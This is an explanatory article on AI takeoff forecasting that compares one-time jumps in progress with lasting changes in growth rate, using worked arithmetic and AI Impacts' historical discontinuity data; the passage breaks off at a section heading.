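# Growth rates versus one-time jumps: which matters more for the speed of AI takeoff

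## Jumps, growth rates and takeoff: the basic terms

A technology can pull ahead of its past trend in two ways. It can gain ten years' worth of progress overnight and then go back to improving at its old pace, or it can start improving twice as fast as before and continue to do so. The overnight gain looks far more impressive for the first few months, but it happens only once, so the lead over the old trend stays at ten years. A technology that improves at double speed starts with no lead, but its lead grows every year.

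Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to expect one-time jumps or changes in growth rates, and about which would matter more for takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The term is also commonly used for the period in which AI transforms the economy.

Three terms describe how progress can speed up. A level jump is a single sudden gain, after which progress continues at the old growth rate. A one-time rate rise is a single increase in the growth rate, which then stays at its new value. In continuing acceleration, the growth rate keeps rising. Continuing acceleration gets a lot of attention in AI because AI systems may come to do the research that improves AI, so each gain in speed could help produce the next.

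### What people mean by takeoff

The loosest description of takeoff, from the research group AI Impacts, is AI's transition from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it more exactly in his book *Superintelligence* as the calendar time between a system at about the human level and one that vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellectual power. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing usages, lists Bostrom's three classes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

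This definition has no agreed test for either end of the interval, so *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, which is about AI's future, proposes measuring takeoff by its effects in the outside world. It imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at roughly the pace of the past two decades, those fields would then make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI will first become vastly superhuman within months, and that centuries' worth of technology will follow within months, weeks or days after that. On the view usually called slow takeoff, the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, or merely to avoid slowing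 down.

Takeoff speed can also be measured by economic output. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. Tom Davidson, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, set the starting point earlier. He was less interested in the period from human-level AI to superintelligence than in the one before it, when AI falls short of humans but already has a huge impact.

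The date when takeoff begins can depend on what is measured. In the fast scenario from Planned Obsolescence, AI systems improve rapidly for months while physical technology hardly improves. Takeoff would therefore seem to begin during those months to someone tracking software, but later to someone tracking factories.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every two years reaches 200 after two years, 400 after four and 3,200 after ten. Its growth rate stays at about 41 percent a year throughout, but it gains 100 in the first two years and 1,600 in the last two.

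Computer chips are the standard real example of exponential growth. The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. The count grew by a factor of about 25 million, which is between 24 and 25 doublings in 50 years, or a doubling time of 2.03 years.

A comparable measure for AI is the time horizon, from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it as a measure of task difficulty. If a model has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a pace that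 more than triples it each year. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that its current set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On an ordinary chart, any exponential trend looks flat for a long time and then shoots up, so a change in its growth rate is hard to see. A logarithmic chart gets around this. Its vertical axis gives equal height to equal factors, so that the climb from 100 to 200 takes up as much room as the climb from 1,600 to 3,200. A constant growth rate then appears as a straight line, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out, and a faster rate as a steeper one. In symbols, if L is the number of doublings so far, t is time and T is the doubling time, then

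L = t / T

and the slope of the line is 1/T.

The three kinds of speed-up have different shapes on such a chart:

- **A level jump is a step.** Let the quantity in the example leap from 100 to 3,200 overnight. Two years later it is at 6,400, because it still doubles every two years. The new line runs parallel to the old one, five doublings higher. In the formula, the jump adds a constant: L = 5 + t/T.
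- **A one-time rate rise is a bend.** Let the doubling time fall from two years to one. The quantity does not leap at all on the day of the change, but from then on the line climbs twice as steeply.
- **Continuing acceleration is an upward curve.** The doubling time falls, and then falls again, so the line never settles at a new slope.

Sliding the old line ten years to the left gives exactly the same new line as raising it by this step. It therefore makes sense to state the size of a jump in years of past progress, meaning the time the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. AI Impacts uses this unit to measure what it calls discontinuities, which are advances that push some measure of progress well above the level expected from its past trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, its page on artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives an example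 from computer chess, where one advance in 2007 equaled a little over five years of earlier progress.

Bends are harder to spot as they happen. A month after the doubling time has halved, the quantity in the example is only about 3 percent above its old path, a gap that noise in the data could easily hide. The research organization Epoch AI has nonetheless found a bend in its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many AI benchmarks. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the growth rate of the best score rose by 90 percent in April 2024. A bend and a step can also happen together, so one of the curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a later Epoch analysis, allows for both a "level shift" and a "slope change" at the same point.

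If the growth rate rises by a fixed amount every year, the curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes vertical. Hyperbolic growth becomes vertical after a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to four years, by which point the formula has produced infinitely many doublings. A real process would run into some physical limit first, but a hyperbola can describe a real trend for a while. Epoch included one among the eight curves it tried on the AI data.

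A steep curve on such a chart can look like a step when data points are sparse. *Continuity Assumptions*, a short essay on this confusion, shows a true mathematical step beside a very steep but continuous slope, and the two are indistinguishable from a distance. AI Impacts concedes a similar point about AI that improves AI. Each round of improvement would be only a little faster than the last, so strictly speaking there would be no discontinuity, but if the rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it might not notice the difference.

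The other caution is that a growth rate depends on what the vertical axis measures. Intelligence has no natural unit, unlike transistors, which are easy to count. A model can jump ahead on a mathematics test and stay on trend in everything else.

### Whether progress breaks from its trend, and how fast it is

Takeoff speed is how much AI progress happens per year, while continuity is whether that progress follows its earlier trend or jumps away from it. The literature on takeoff has often conflated the two. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of an online textbook from a French AI safety center, describes continuity as a measure of "surprise" and notes that many people use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably.

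History has examples of all four combinations.

World economic output grows slowly and continuously. It doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is a growth rate of a little under 3 percent a year.

Transistor counts have grown continuously and fast. They doubled more than twelve times in the time the world economy now takes to double once, and an engineer could have predicted most of that growth by extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

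Progress can be both discontinuous and slow, as it was with Isambard Kingdom Brunel's giant steamship, the *Great Eastern*. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), the ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on many measures no one built a larger one for about forty years.

Progress in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some critical temperature, was discontinuous and fast. The first one, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin. The record rose slowly over the following decades, and physicists came to think that theory ruled out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, an unexpected material, was a superconductor at around that limit. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin in 1987, and by 1988 the record was about 125. Grace regards this as a case where a new technology brought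 "a new rate of progress" more than a jump. It also shows that the categories fit only loosely, since the 1987 discovery was both a large step and the start of faster progress.

Whether progress breaks from a trend depends on which trend is used. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the example of the industrial revolution. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so anyone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated later progress, even if it never jumped in any single year. For AI, a continuous takeoff usually means one without large jumps above trend, though the trend itself can still bend or curve upward.

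Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth takeoff, but many readers took it to mean one that lasts a long time. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that people on the forum LessWrong had wasted a lot of time arguing past each other as a result, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon leans toward expecting a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner, since AI would already be helping to build better AI along the way.

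Growth can also be fast without its rate continuing to rise. CeSIA's textbook associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with growth whose rate keeps rising. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but exponential growth can be arbitrarily fast if its doubling time is short enough. For example, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which classifies well-known positions in the debate, describes the economist Robin Hanson as expecting no sudden jump in capability and no runaway feedback loop, but still an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Once the new rate has set in, this forecast involves no jump or continuing acceleration, yet growth would be by far the fastest in history.

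### What depends on the difference

The most practical consequence is warning time. If progress is continuous, people can use the trend to predict roughly what AI will be able to do next year, and CeSIA argues that they can also test safety measures on weaker systems with some confidence that the measures will work on stronger ones. A jump would undermine both. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that in a discontinuous takeoff, capabilities could suddenly outrun existing safeguards and rules. Separately, it warns that a fast takeoff gives society too little time to work out a response or coordinate on one.

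Even an accurate forecast can be of little use. If a dangerous ability steadily doubled every week, everyone could predict it, but no legislature could pass a law in time. A jump in a slow-moving field would surprise people once, but they might then have decades to adjust.

The distinction also matters for interpreting historical evidence. AI Impacts has searched the record of past technologies for discontinuities. The number it finds is evidence about how often progress jumps above its trend, but much less direct evidence about how steep the trend itself may become. Even if the record showed that jumps are rare and led us to expect none in AI, it would give us almost no information about whether the doubling time will be seven months or seven days.

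The claim at issue is that a lasting rise in the growth rate matters more for the speed of takeoff than a single jump. The claim has a modest form, in which the growth rate rises once, and an ambitious form, in which it keeps rising. Comparing a jump with either kind of rise requires numbers for the size of the jump, the new growth rate and the period over which they are compared.

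## The arithmetic of a jump against a faster rate

Take a technology that improves along a steady exponential trend. Its level after t years is

A(t) = A₀ e^(gt)

where A₀ is the level today and g is the growth rate under continuous compounding. A jump multiplies the level by some factor J. The old trend would have taken D years to grow by the same factor, where

D = ln(J) / g

In the earlier example, the quantity doubled every two years, so g is about 0.35, and it jumped from 100 to 3,200, so J is 32. D is then ten years, as before, and the lead stays at ten years because growth continues at the old rate.

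Now leave the level alone and multiply the growth rate by k. In t years the technology makes kt years' worth of past progress, while the old trend would have made t. The lead is therefore (k − 1)t years, and it catches up with the jump's lead when

t = D / (k − 1)

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a small example of such a speed-up, in which a society achieves in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101. Here k is 1.01, so the lead after a century is one year, and matching a ten-year jump would take a thousand years. A doubled rate matches a ten-year jump after ten years and a 100-year jump after 100. A tenfold rate matches the 100-year jump after about 11 years.

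| Change in the growth rate | Matches a 10-year jump after | Matches a 100-year jump after |
|---|---|---|
| Rises once by 1 percent | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Doubles once | 10 years | 100 years |
| Rises tenfold once | 1.1 years | 11.1 years |
| Rises by 1 percent every year | 42 years | 115 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.4 years | 6.2 years |

The size of a "ten-year jump" depends heavily on the field. At the growth rates given earlier, ten years of progress would raise world output by about a third but multiply METR's time horizon by about 145,000. A two-hour time horizon would become one of about 145 years of full-time work for an expert.

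A nearly flat trend makes D enormous, since even a small gain then equals centuries of past progress. It makes k enormous too, however, and the two effects largely cancel. If g′ is the new growth rate, the crossover time is also

t = ln(J) / (g′ − g)

For a 32-fold jump and a new doubling time of one year, this gives ten years if the old doubling time was two years, and five if the old trend was flat. The calculation fails only when the quantity starts at zero. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of scooters of a particular brand, which goes from zero to one on the first day of production. Because that counts as infinitely many years of progress, AI Impacts treats such cases separately.

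### Trying the formula on real figures

The crossover formula also works for a trend that rises by a fixed amount each year, with D equal to the size of the gain divided by the yearly amount. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A measure that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development has now taken it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the measure had been growing by a third of a percent a year, the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

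Two cases in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) include both a jump and a change of rate. One is the 1987 discovery in superconductors, which put the record temperature 140 years ahead of its trend. The yearly gain also rose roughly 14-fold, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. The faster rate would need about 11 years to contribute as much as the jump. AI Impacts looked for jumps in this record only up to 1993. In the six years from 1987 to then, the faster rate would add the equivalent of about 77 years of progress at the old rate, a little over half of what the jump added.

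The jump in aviation was much smaller. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, beat the airspeed trend by 19 years, and the average yearly gain rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. The extra 113 miles per hour each year would match the jump in 2.7 years.

*The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, considered whether AI able to do most human work would bring explosive growth. They defined this as at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Output per person grew by roughly 2 percent a year in the 20th century, and Clancy calculated that ten years at 20 percent would bring about 90 years of progress at the old rate. He pointed out that 90 years was enough to get from covered wagons to rockets. The total is about 90 years rather than 100 because economists usually quote growth as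 a yearly percentage, which already includes compounding within the year.

The exact figure is slightly higher. Ten years at 20 percent multiply output by 6.19, and

ln(6.19) / ln(1.02) ≈ 92 years

Ten years of growth at 20 percent equals about 92 years at 2 percent. The old trend would have covered ten of those years, so the lead is 82 years. Setting k to 10 in the simple formula gives 90, which is too high because, with compounding, 20 percent a year is only about 9.2 times as fast as 2 percent. Clancy put the chance of such growth at 10 to 20 percent, while Besiroglu put it at 65 percent.

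### A rate that keeps rising

When the growth rate keeps changing, the lead is the sum of all the extra progress made along the way. If m(s) is the number of times faster than the old rate progress is at time s, then

lead(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (m(s) − 1) ds

A constant multiplier k gives (k − 1)t again. If the rate doubles every year, m(s) is 2^s, and the integral becomes

lead(t) = (2^t − 1) / ln 2 − t

After one year, this lead is less than half a year. It grows to about seven years after three years, 40 years after five, and 85 years after six, and it matches a 100-year jump after about 6.2 years.

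A jump ten times the size keeps its lead ten times as long against a rate that rises only once, but the extra size helps much less against a rate that doubles every year. In that case, a 1,000-year jump stays ahead for about 9.5 years, only a little over three years longer than a 100-year jump. This is the best mathematical support for the ambitious form of the claim.

How soon a rising rate of progress matches a one-time jump depends on how quickly the rate rises. If the rate increases each year by its original amount, so that progress runs at double speed after one year and triple speed after two, the lead over the original path after t years is t²/2 years of progress. That matches a 100-year jump after about 14 years. Ord considers a succession of 1 percent speed-ups. If one arrived every year, they would take about 115 years to match the same jump, even with compounding. Ord adds that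 if each speed-up also hastened the next, growth would become hyperbolic. Whether AI can raise its own rate of progress in this way depends on how much each improvement helps human or AI researchers make the next.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar reasoning to claim that this century would bring the equivalent of 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. He believed that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, and a century of such doubling produces about 14,800 years of progress. That total is roughly the size he claimed, although CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, says a little number-crunching shows that he must be wildly wrong. Most of the progress comes at the end of the century. If the rate stopped rising after 50 years and stayed at 32 times today's, the total would fall to about 2,000 years, so the claim depends mainly on the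 doubling continuing for the full hundred years.

### What fades after a jump

A one-time jump in an exponential trend has a lasting effect on the level. A technology that jumps to 32 times its old level and then grows at its old rate will still be at 32 times the old trend in twenty years, and the absolute gap will be much larger.

A fixed additive gain does fade. Suppose that a laboratory's stock of computer chips doubles every two years, and that it once receives an extra delivery of 3,100 chips, which do nothing to speed up later purchases. The delivery looks the same as a 32-fold jump on the first day, but soon makes very little difference:

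| Years afterward | Old trend | With a 32-fold jump | With 3,100 extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 102,400 | 6,300 |
| 20 | 102,400 | 3,276,800 | 105,500 |

The 32-fold jump is worth ten years of past progress in every row. The extra chips are worth ten years at first, about two years after a decade, and only a month after two decades.

Ord calls a fixed addition a "gain", a proportional increase an "enhancement", and a shift of the whole curve to an earlier date an "advancement". The curve in Ord's essay tracks the value of human civilization at each moment, while the curve here tracks technology. An advancement and an enhancement act alike on an exponential curve but have different effects on most others.

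What does shrink after a multiplicative jump is its share of total progress. Counting from just before the jump, a technology that continues at its old rate has made D + t years of progress after t years, so the jump's share is

D / (D + t)

A jump worth ten years of progress makes up half of all progress, counting the jump itself, after ten years and a tenth after 90. If the growth rate doubles at the same time, the jump's share falls faster, to a third after ten years. Someone looking back a century later would attribute most of the progress to steady growth, even though everything would still be 32 times better than without the jump.

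A one-time jump can be worth a great deal even if it leaves output only slightly higher than it would have been. Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* considers a case in which output per person in the United States grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year, then returns to 2 percent. Americans stay 0.1 percent richer from then on, which amounts to about $90 per person in the first year. Clancy estimates the total value at about $1.2 trillion, counting the extra income over the working lives of today's population and a matching improvement in health. A jump can therefore still matter even as it becomes a smaller share of total progress.

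### How long the faster rate has to last

In its boldest version, the claim is that a lasting rise in the growth rate beats any single jump, however large. Given unlimited time and unlimited room to grow, that is correct, since D / (k − 1) is a finite number for every finite jump and every k above 1. Over a limited horizon of H years, the faster rate wins only if

(k − 1) H > D

Over two years, doubling the rate of progress adds two years' worth of progress at the old rate, far less than a ten-year jump. Even a rate that doubles every year adds only about 2.3 years' worth. To beat the ten-year jump, the rate would have to rise immediately to more than six times its old level, and to beat a 100-year jump, more than 51 times. Two years is a realistic horizon for a government drafting a law or a company trying to catch a rival. If the jump carries the technology past some decisive threshold,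 the faster rate may also overtake the jump too late to matter.

The faster rate takes even longer to catch up if people care about the benefits accumulated over the whole period as well as the position at the end. Suppose each year's benefit is proportional to the lead in that year. Over H years, the total benefit is then proportional to D × H for the jump and (k − 1)H²/2 for the faster rate, so the faster rate needs twice as long to draw level. A doubled rate would overtake a ten-year jump after ten years, but its total benefit would take 20 years to match the jump's.

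To overtake a jump, the faster rate also has to last long enough. If progress runs at k times the old rate for T years and then returns to normal, the lead stops growing at (k − 1)T years. Two years at five times the old rate produce a lead of eight years, which is less than the lead from a ten-year jump. In Clancy's example, growth rises from 2 to 2.1 percent for one year. That is a twentieth above the old rate, so the economy ends up a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days, ahead of its old path.

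A temporary rise in the growth rate leaves the same kind of fixed lead as a jump. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes a short burst of faster progress that leaves everything a year ahead of where it would have been. At a high enough rate, the burst could last only a month or a day, and a jump is the extreme case in which the whole year's progress happens at once.

A rate rise can also fade. Suppose the rate doubles, and the extra speed then halves every five years. The lead keeps growing but levels off at 5 / ln 2, or about 7.2 years, so it never reaches ten. It would eventually match a ten-year jump only if the extra speed took about seven years or more to halve, so the claim depends on the rise lasting.

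Ord argues that if a speed-up was going to happen anyway, whoever triggers it early contributes only a fixed lead. For example, bringing a doubling of the growth rate forward by two years puts a technology ahead by only two years of progress at the old rate. Ord thinks this probably applies to the agricultural revolution, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. This matters for judging how much credit a discovery or a company deserves, but not for the speed of takeoff, which depends on how steep the growth curve actually is.

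### When growth runs into a ceiling

All these calculations assume the old trend could have continued indefinitely. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches a limit. Suppose the quantity in the example follows a logistic curve, a standard S-curve, that starts at 100, doubles about every two years at first, and has a ceiling of 10,000. A ten-year jump moves it ten years along this curve at once, while a doubled rate moves it along the curve twice as fast.

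| Years afterward | Old trend | Ten-year jump | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,443 | 100 |
| 5 | 541 | 6,465 | 2,443 |
| 10 | 2,443 | 9,118 | 9,118 |
| 20 | 9,118 | 9,970 | 9,999 |

The doubled rate still catches up after ten years, as the formula predicts. But by then both have reached 91 percent of the maximum, and ten years later the faster rate leads by only 0.3 percent. The jump was far ahead while there was still much to gain. The old trend eventually nears the maximum too, so on an S-curve even a multiplicative jump's lead over it shrinks.

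With a hard ceiling, where growth continues at full speed and then stops, the condition is simple. Let R be the distance to the ceiling in years of past progress. The technology that jumped reaches the ceiling after R − D years, and the one with the faster rate after R / k. The faster rate gets there first only if

R > kD / (k − 1)

A doubled rate of progress can overtake a one-time jump only if the ceiling on progress is more than twice the size of the jump away. Suppose the ceiling is 15 years away at the past rate. After a ten-year jump, progress at the past rate reaches the ceiling in five years. A doubled rate without the jump takes seven and a half years, so it never takes the lead.

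*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, an analysis of the feedback loops that could speed up AI, estimates that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) could increase by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude, or 66 to 100 doublings, before it hits physical limits. Besiroglu said in 2023 that training compute had been doubling every six months for a decade. At that pace, the remaining increase equals 33 to 50 years of past progress, or fewer if the past trend includes better algorithms. A 100-year jump would therefore be impossible on this measure. A doubled rate would have enough room to overtake a ten-year jump, but not a 30-year one, and a tenfold rate could last at most five years before reaching those limits.

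## What counting discontinuities in years of past progress shows and misses

The arithmetic shows how much a jump or a faster growth rate matters once it has happened, but not how often either happens. The largest attempt to find out is AI Impacts' investigation of past technologies, which supplied several of the examples above. Its researchers measured jumps systematically but noted changes in the growth rate only in passing, and their method for measuring jumps hides some accelerations.

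### From a new record to a number of years

AI Impacts began its investigation with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. It collected them from friends and readers, offered a bounty for more, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then chose what to measure for each case. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, for example, could have changed how many pounds of cotton a worker cleaned per day, what cleaned cotton cost, or how many workers were injured. A jump in one of these measures would not necessarily appear in the others. The researchers often chose a measure because it had usable data.

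AI Impacts next estimated how fast the measure had been improving before each new record. It assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed some other curve, picked the stretch of history that seemed relevant, and took the average rate between its first and last points. If a new record comes n years after the previous one and represents p years of progress at that rate, the discontinuity is p − n years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

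Finally, a researcher judged by eye, without a statistical test, whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. A record centuries ahead of the best-guess line may not count as robust if the earlier data are so sparse or noisy that many other lines would fit them about as well.

AI Impacts points out an odd consequence of subtracting the elapsed years. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth overnight, p and n are both 100, so the discontinuity is zero.

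### What the search found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years of past progress, 39 of them large. Only 63 events caused these 88 discontinuities, because some events affected several trends. Ten events produced a large and robust discontinuity in at least one trend, while the other 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. The ten range from the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, to the superconductor of 1987, and include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. The underlying data contain errors, but Grace would be surprised if this list of ten gained or lost more than three events after corrections.

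On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for about 14 percent of the total progress in a trend. In the 12 trends that had at least one, they accounted for 38 percent. They were rare, at about one per thousand years in the average trend, though Grace had expected even fewer.

Someone who knew nothing else about AI might therefore start by assuming about a one-in-seven chance that a milestone such as human-level ability will arrive in a large jump. That estimate is probably too high, because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked discontinuous. It describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar technologies.

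The number of discontinuities also depends heavily on the type of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not the main point of the product, such as the size of ships. These trends contained 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Three trends tracked something closer to overall value, such as the real price of books. None of them had a clear discontinuity, although Grace warns that they were also the hardest to measure. So one feature of a technology can jump while its usefulness improves fairly smoothly.

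Only two of the trends involved AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the previous trend, but that trend covered only two years.

The other 86 percent of progress includes smaller jumps, jumps that were not robust, and everything a technology gained while it was improving faster than before. It therefore was not all steady growth, and the 14 percent figure cannot be used to compare jumps with changes in the growth rate.

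### Why an acceleration can go uncounted

Suppose a technology has improved by one unit a year for a century. Its rate then quadruples permanently, and it sets a new record every year. Each record brings four years' worth of past progress in one year, so it is three years ahead of expectations. After 40 years the technology is 120 years ahead of its old path, yet AI Impacts would have counted no discontinuities.

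This happens because AI Impacts measures each record from the previous record, not from the old trend line. Measured from the old line, the lead would be three years, then six, then nine, and pass ten in the fourth year. Updating the trend raises the expected rate, which makes the acceleration even harder to detect. Ten years after the change, the average rate since the beginning would be about 1.27 units a year, and each new record would be only about two years ahead of the trend.

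The result also depends on how often records come. If the rate rises to k times its old value and records are n years apart, the first new record is

(k − 1)n

years ahead. With a quadrupled rate and a record every four years, that is 12 years, which counts as a moderate discontinuity. If no record enters the data for 40 years, the entire lead of 120 years appears at once and counts as a large one. The technology has improved at exactly the same pace in all three cases.

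Even when records are far apart, a permanent acceleration will usually add only one or two discontinuities to the count. After one surprising record, the researchers keep the old trend. After two in a row, they generally conclude that a faster period has begun and measure the third and later records against a new trend. This is sensible for forecasting, since anyone who has underestimated progress twice should expect more of it. But a technology can then improve very fast for decades without adding to the count.

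### Accelerations in light, land speed and books

The table lists five trends in which the researchers found a marked change of pace.

| Measure | Old pace | New pace | Discontinuities around the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of the brightest light | About 0.4 percent a year | About 90 percent a year | About 1,000 years, not robust |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | None of ten years on a single trend |
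| Book production | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years | 180 and 138 years, neither robust |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 140 years, robust, and two smaller ones |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 19 years, robust |

Light intensity is the most extreme case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* begins in 424 BC with burning glasses, lenses that focus sunlight to start fires. For more than two thousand years, the most intense light people could produce grew by less than half a percent a year. Manhattan Project scientists then detonated explosives surrounded by argon gas to photograph the implosion of plutonium, and the flash was about 1,000 years ahead of the trend. The first laser followed in 1960, and for the next fifteen years the record doubled about every four months.

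None of the lasers counts as a discontinuity. After the argon flash, the researchers restarted the trend from an arc lamp of 1936, so the new baseline included the flash's own jump. They restarted it again at 1961, from the first laser. Grace also judged that the argon flash was not a robust discontinuity, so the history of light intensity contains none.

AI Impacts puts the later growth in light intensity at 190 percent a year from 1943 to 2008, while Grace puts it at 90 percent. The lower figure is much more plausible, because the most intense lasers exceed an argon flash by 16 orders of magnitude, which is about 76 percent a year over 65 years. Growth of 190 percent a year would have produced about 30 orders of magnitude.

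The fast growth after the argon flash produced a gain of 16 orders of magnitude, which would have taken more than 9,000 years at the old rate. That is about nine times as much progress as the flash itself added. This is a striking example in favor of the claim that growth rates matter more than jumps, but the count of discontinuities includes only the flash.

Land speed resembles the imaginary technology with yearly records. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year before the second jet-propelled car in 1964, and by 164 miles per hour each year from then through 1965. The new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of a single straight trend line. When the researchers instead fitted several straight lines to the history, they found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years. Grace concludes that the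 changes in the rate of progress were the more basic event. But progress stopped in 1970 and did not resume for 27 years.

Discontinuities are too easy to find in the data on books. *Historic trends in book production*, another page from AI Impacts, uses estimates of how many books Western Europe produced in the preceding century, given every 100 years until 1500 and every 50 years after that. Johannes Gutenberg invented his printing press around 1439, and the figure for 1500 is 180 years ahead of trend. But the figures for 900 and 1200, when scribes still copied every book by hand, are also ahead of trend, by 161 and 134 years. When data points are a century apart, ordinary irregularities can easily amount to a century of progress.

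The change in the growth rate is clearer. Book production had doubled every 104 years before printing and doubled every 43 years afterward. In about 127 years, the faster growth would raise production as far above the old trend as a 180-year jump would. Over the three centuries from 1500 to 1800, it would multiply production by about 126, compared with about seven at the old rate. The early estimates rely on many corrections for lost manuscripts, so the true change may have been larger or smaller.

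The historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who made these estimates, also suggest why the rate changed. In the Middle Ages, the number of universities and monasteries and the growth of cities explained about 60 percent of the variation in book production. Printing made books cheaper, which gave more people a reason to learn to read, and the larger market allowed printers to lower prices further. On this account, printing started a process that kept increasing demand, rather than just lowering prices once.

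### How a slow past inflates a jump

Measuring jumps in years of past progress can also exaggerate them, because even a small gain equals centuries of progress when the past trend is nearly flat. The Washington Monument, completed in 1884, was only about 6 percent taller than Lincoln Cathedral, the previous tallest structure ever built, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* counts it as a discontinuity of 106 years. Rouen Cathedral became the tallest structure then standing in 1876 by less than four meters, and that gain counts as a discontinuity of 307 years.

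The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on which trend it is measured against. At 300 meters, the Eiffel Tower was about 131 meters taller than the Washington Monument. The record for the tallest structure ever built had risen by little more than a centimeter a year since prehistory, so by that trend the tower was a discontinuity of about 10,000 years. The record among structures still standing had risen from 147.3 meters in 1874 to 169.3 in 1884, or 2.2 meters a year. At that rate, a gain of 131 meters would have taken about 59 years. It came five years after the 1884 record, so the discontinuity was 54 years.

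The number of years of progress that the *Great Eastern*, Brunel's steamship of 1858, represents depends on the shape of the curve used for the past trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record for civilian ships, so it used the largest British warships as a substitute. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of those warships by cargo capacity, and 407 by weight.

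But the warships had not been growing at a constant rate. Their cargo capacity fits a hyperbola much better, of the form

Tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. As the expression in the inner brackets approaches zero, the tonnage approaches infinity, which would happen in about 1869. A forecaster who trusted this curve would have expected ships of any size by then, so nothing launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. By weight, the corresponding figure is 13 years. The Royal Navy's own ships had 11 discontinuities in cargo capacity and six in weight relative to the usual trends, and all of them disappear on a hyperbola.

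Neither curve correctly predicted how long ordinary ships would take to catch up with the *Great Eastern*. The exponential implied more than four centuries and the hyperbola about a decade, but a ship of greater gross tonnage appeared in 1901, after 43 years. Nuño Sempere compared ships by length in *Discontinuous Progress* and found that others took 41 years to surpass it.

The case matters for AI because a continuing acceleration can look like a series of jumps if you fit an exponential to it. Other trends in the data show signs of this. The researchers described ten trends as linear at some points and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. The 20 trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any.

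### Jumps and rate changes often coincide

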